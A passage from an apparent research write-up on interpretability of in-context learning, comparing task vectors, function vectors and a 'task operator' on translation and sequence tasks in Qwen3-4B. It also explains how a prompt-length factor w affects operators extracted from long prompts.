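| Query only | 2% | 0% | 0% | 38% |
| Task vector (Hendel and colleagues) | 53% | 6% | 2% | 41% |
| Function vector (Todd and colleagues) | 64% | 6% | 2% | 42% |
| Task operator | 72% | 52% | 28% | 76% |
| Eight examples in the prompt | 71% | 48% | 38% | 80% |

The operator's advantage comes partly from acting at many more positions, not just from scaling. When Xiong and colleagues restricted it to the fixed words of the prompt in Qwen3-4B, translation stayed at 67%, but reversing fell from 39% to 8%. Reversing a sequence thus requires changes at the words of the sequence and the answer, which a vector at the last token cannot make.

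At the fixed words, translation accuracy fell to zero when the operator used only the scaling or only the addition. The same happened on the other word and sequence tasks. Additive vectors can still work, since a function vector reached 95% on converting text to capitals in the same model. The addition-only operator changes every head in every layer, so its errors can build up through the network.

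The factor $w$ also depends on the length of the prompt, information that an even average over the examples loses. If attention is spread evenly over the query's $q$ tokens and the examples' $c$ tokens, then $w=q/(q+c)$. With five query tokens, $w$ falls from 0.1 to 0.01 as the examples grow from 45 tokens to 495. This is a problem when researchers extract an operator from a long prompt. When the task was reversing or removing duplicates, the operator's accuracy first rose with the number of examples and then fell, which Xiong and colleagues attribute to $w$ being close to zero. Averaging operators from separate batches of eight examples prevented the decline. With 64 examples, the averaged operator removed duplicates more accurately than the model did when it read all 64 in one prompt.
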